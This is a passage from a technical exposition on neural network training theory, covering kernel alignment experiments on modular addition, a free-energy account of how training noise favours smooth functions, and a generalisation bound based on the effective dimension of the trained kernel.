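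Two larger experiments tested its consequences. In the first, 7,560 networks learned addition modulo 23 with different learning rates and weight decay strengths. As predicted, the number of updates before they began to generalise was inversely proportional to the product of the two settings. A grid of 1,890 small transformers followed the same law, although the theorem does not cover them. As the paper acknowledges, linear models with fixed features also obey this law, which weakens the evidence.

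The second experiment changed the kernel directly. The networks in each of 40 pairs learned addition modulo 97 from the same data and initial weights. For the first 3,000 updates, one network in each pair was trained with an extra penalty that pulled its kernel towards that of a previously trained network. These networks reached 50% accuracy on new examples after 13,528 updates on average, compared with 20,200 for the others. Since the two groups trained identically after update 3,000, the early change to the network must have caused the faster generalisation. However, the penalty may have changed more than the kernel, so the experiment supports the general account more strongly than it supports the one-direction equations.

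### What noise adds

Alignment in these examples comes from the errors, with no randomness after the start of training. Zhang and colleagues propose a second cause that acts only when training is noisy. Let $M$ be the operator $JJ^*$ over the data distribution, whose eigenvalues are the speeds at which errors decay. Let $B$ measure how quickly the supply of parameter settings that produce a function runs out as the function moves in a given direction. They combine the two in a quantity that physicists would call a free energy,

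$$\frac{\tau}{2} \log \det (I + MB),$$

where $\tau$ is the strength of the noise. Lower values are statistically favoured.

Suppose $M$ has eigenvalues 4 and 1, and $B$ has eigenvalues 3 and 1. If the two operators share eigenvectors and the large eigenvalues are paired, the determinant is $13 \times 2 = 26$. Pairing large with small gives $5 \times 4 = 20$. Zhang and colleagues prove that pairing large with small always gives the minimum when $B$ has no negative eigenvalues, so noise favours fast learning in directions that many parameter settings can realise. For ReLU networks they argue, under further statistical assumptions, that these are the smooth directions, because rough functions require more rearrangement of the places where the network bends.

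The theorem compares different orientations of $M$ while holding the current function and $B$ fixed. It does not prove that training reaches the best orientation, because rotating $M$ in a real network generally changes the function and $B$ too. The theorem also assumes noise of equal strength in all function-space directions. Training on a stream of new examples with noisy labels can produce such noise, but random batches from a finite dataset do not. The effect vanishes as the noise goes to zero, so it cannot explain alignment under gradient flow.

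### Generalisation with the trained kernel

If the kernel moves, its initial eigenvalues need not say much about how the trained network generalises. Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry*, derive a bound from the gradients at the end of training. They measure how much the predictions change on average when a fresh noisy label replaces one of the $N$ training labels. For Gaussian label noise of variance $s^2$, the mean squared change is at most $4 s^2 D / N$, where $D$ is the expected effective dimension of the trained model. When the curvature of the network function is negligible,

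$$\text{effective dimension} = \sum_j \left( \frac{\mu_j}{\mu_j + \lambda} \right)^2,$$

where the $\mu_j$ are the eigenvalues of $G/N$ at the trained parameters and $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay. The general formula includes the curvature of the loss.

Concentrating the kernel in fewer directions lowers the effective dimension. A hundred eigenvalues equal to $\lambda$ give an effective dimension of 25, while ten eigenvalues equal to $10\lambda$, which have the same sum, give 8.3. In experiments on synthetic and benchmark data, Kharel and colleagues found that training compressed the gradients in this way.

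The bound applies to any sufficiently smooth model at a local minimum, provided the loss curves upwards in every direction there and the chosen minimum varies regularly with the labels. It limits the gap between the training error and the error on fresh labels at the same inputs. A small effective dimension therefore does not guarantee accurate predictions, since a kernel concentrated in the wrong directions would also have a small effective dimension.
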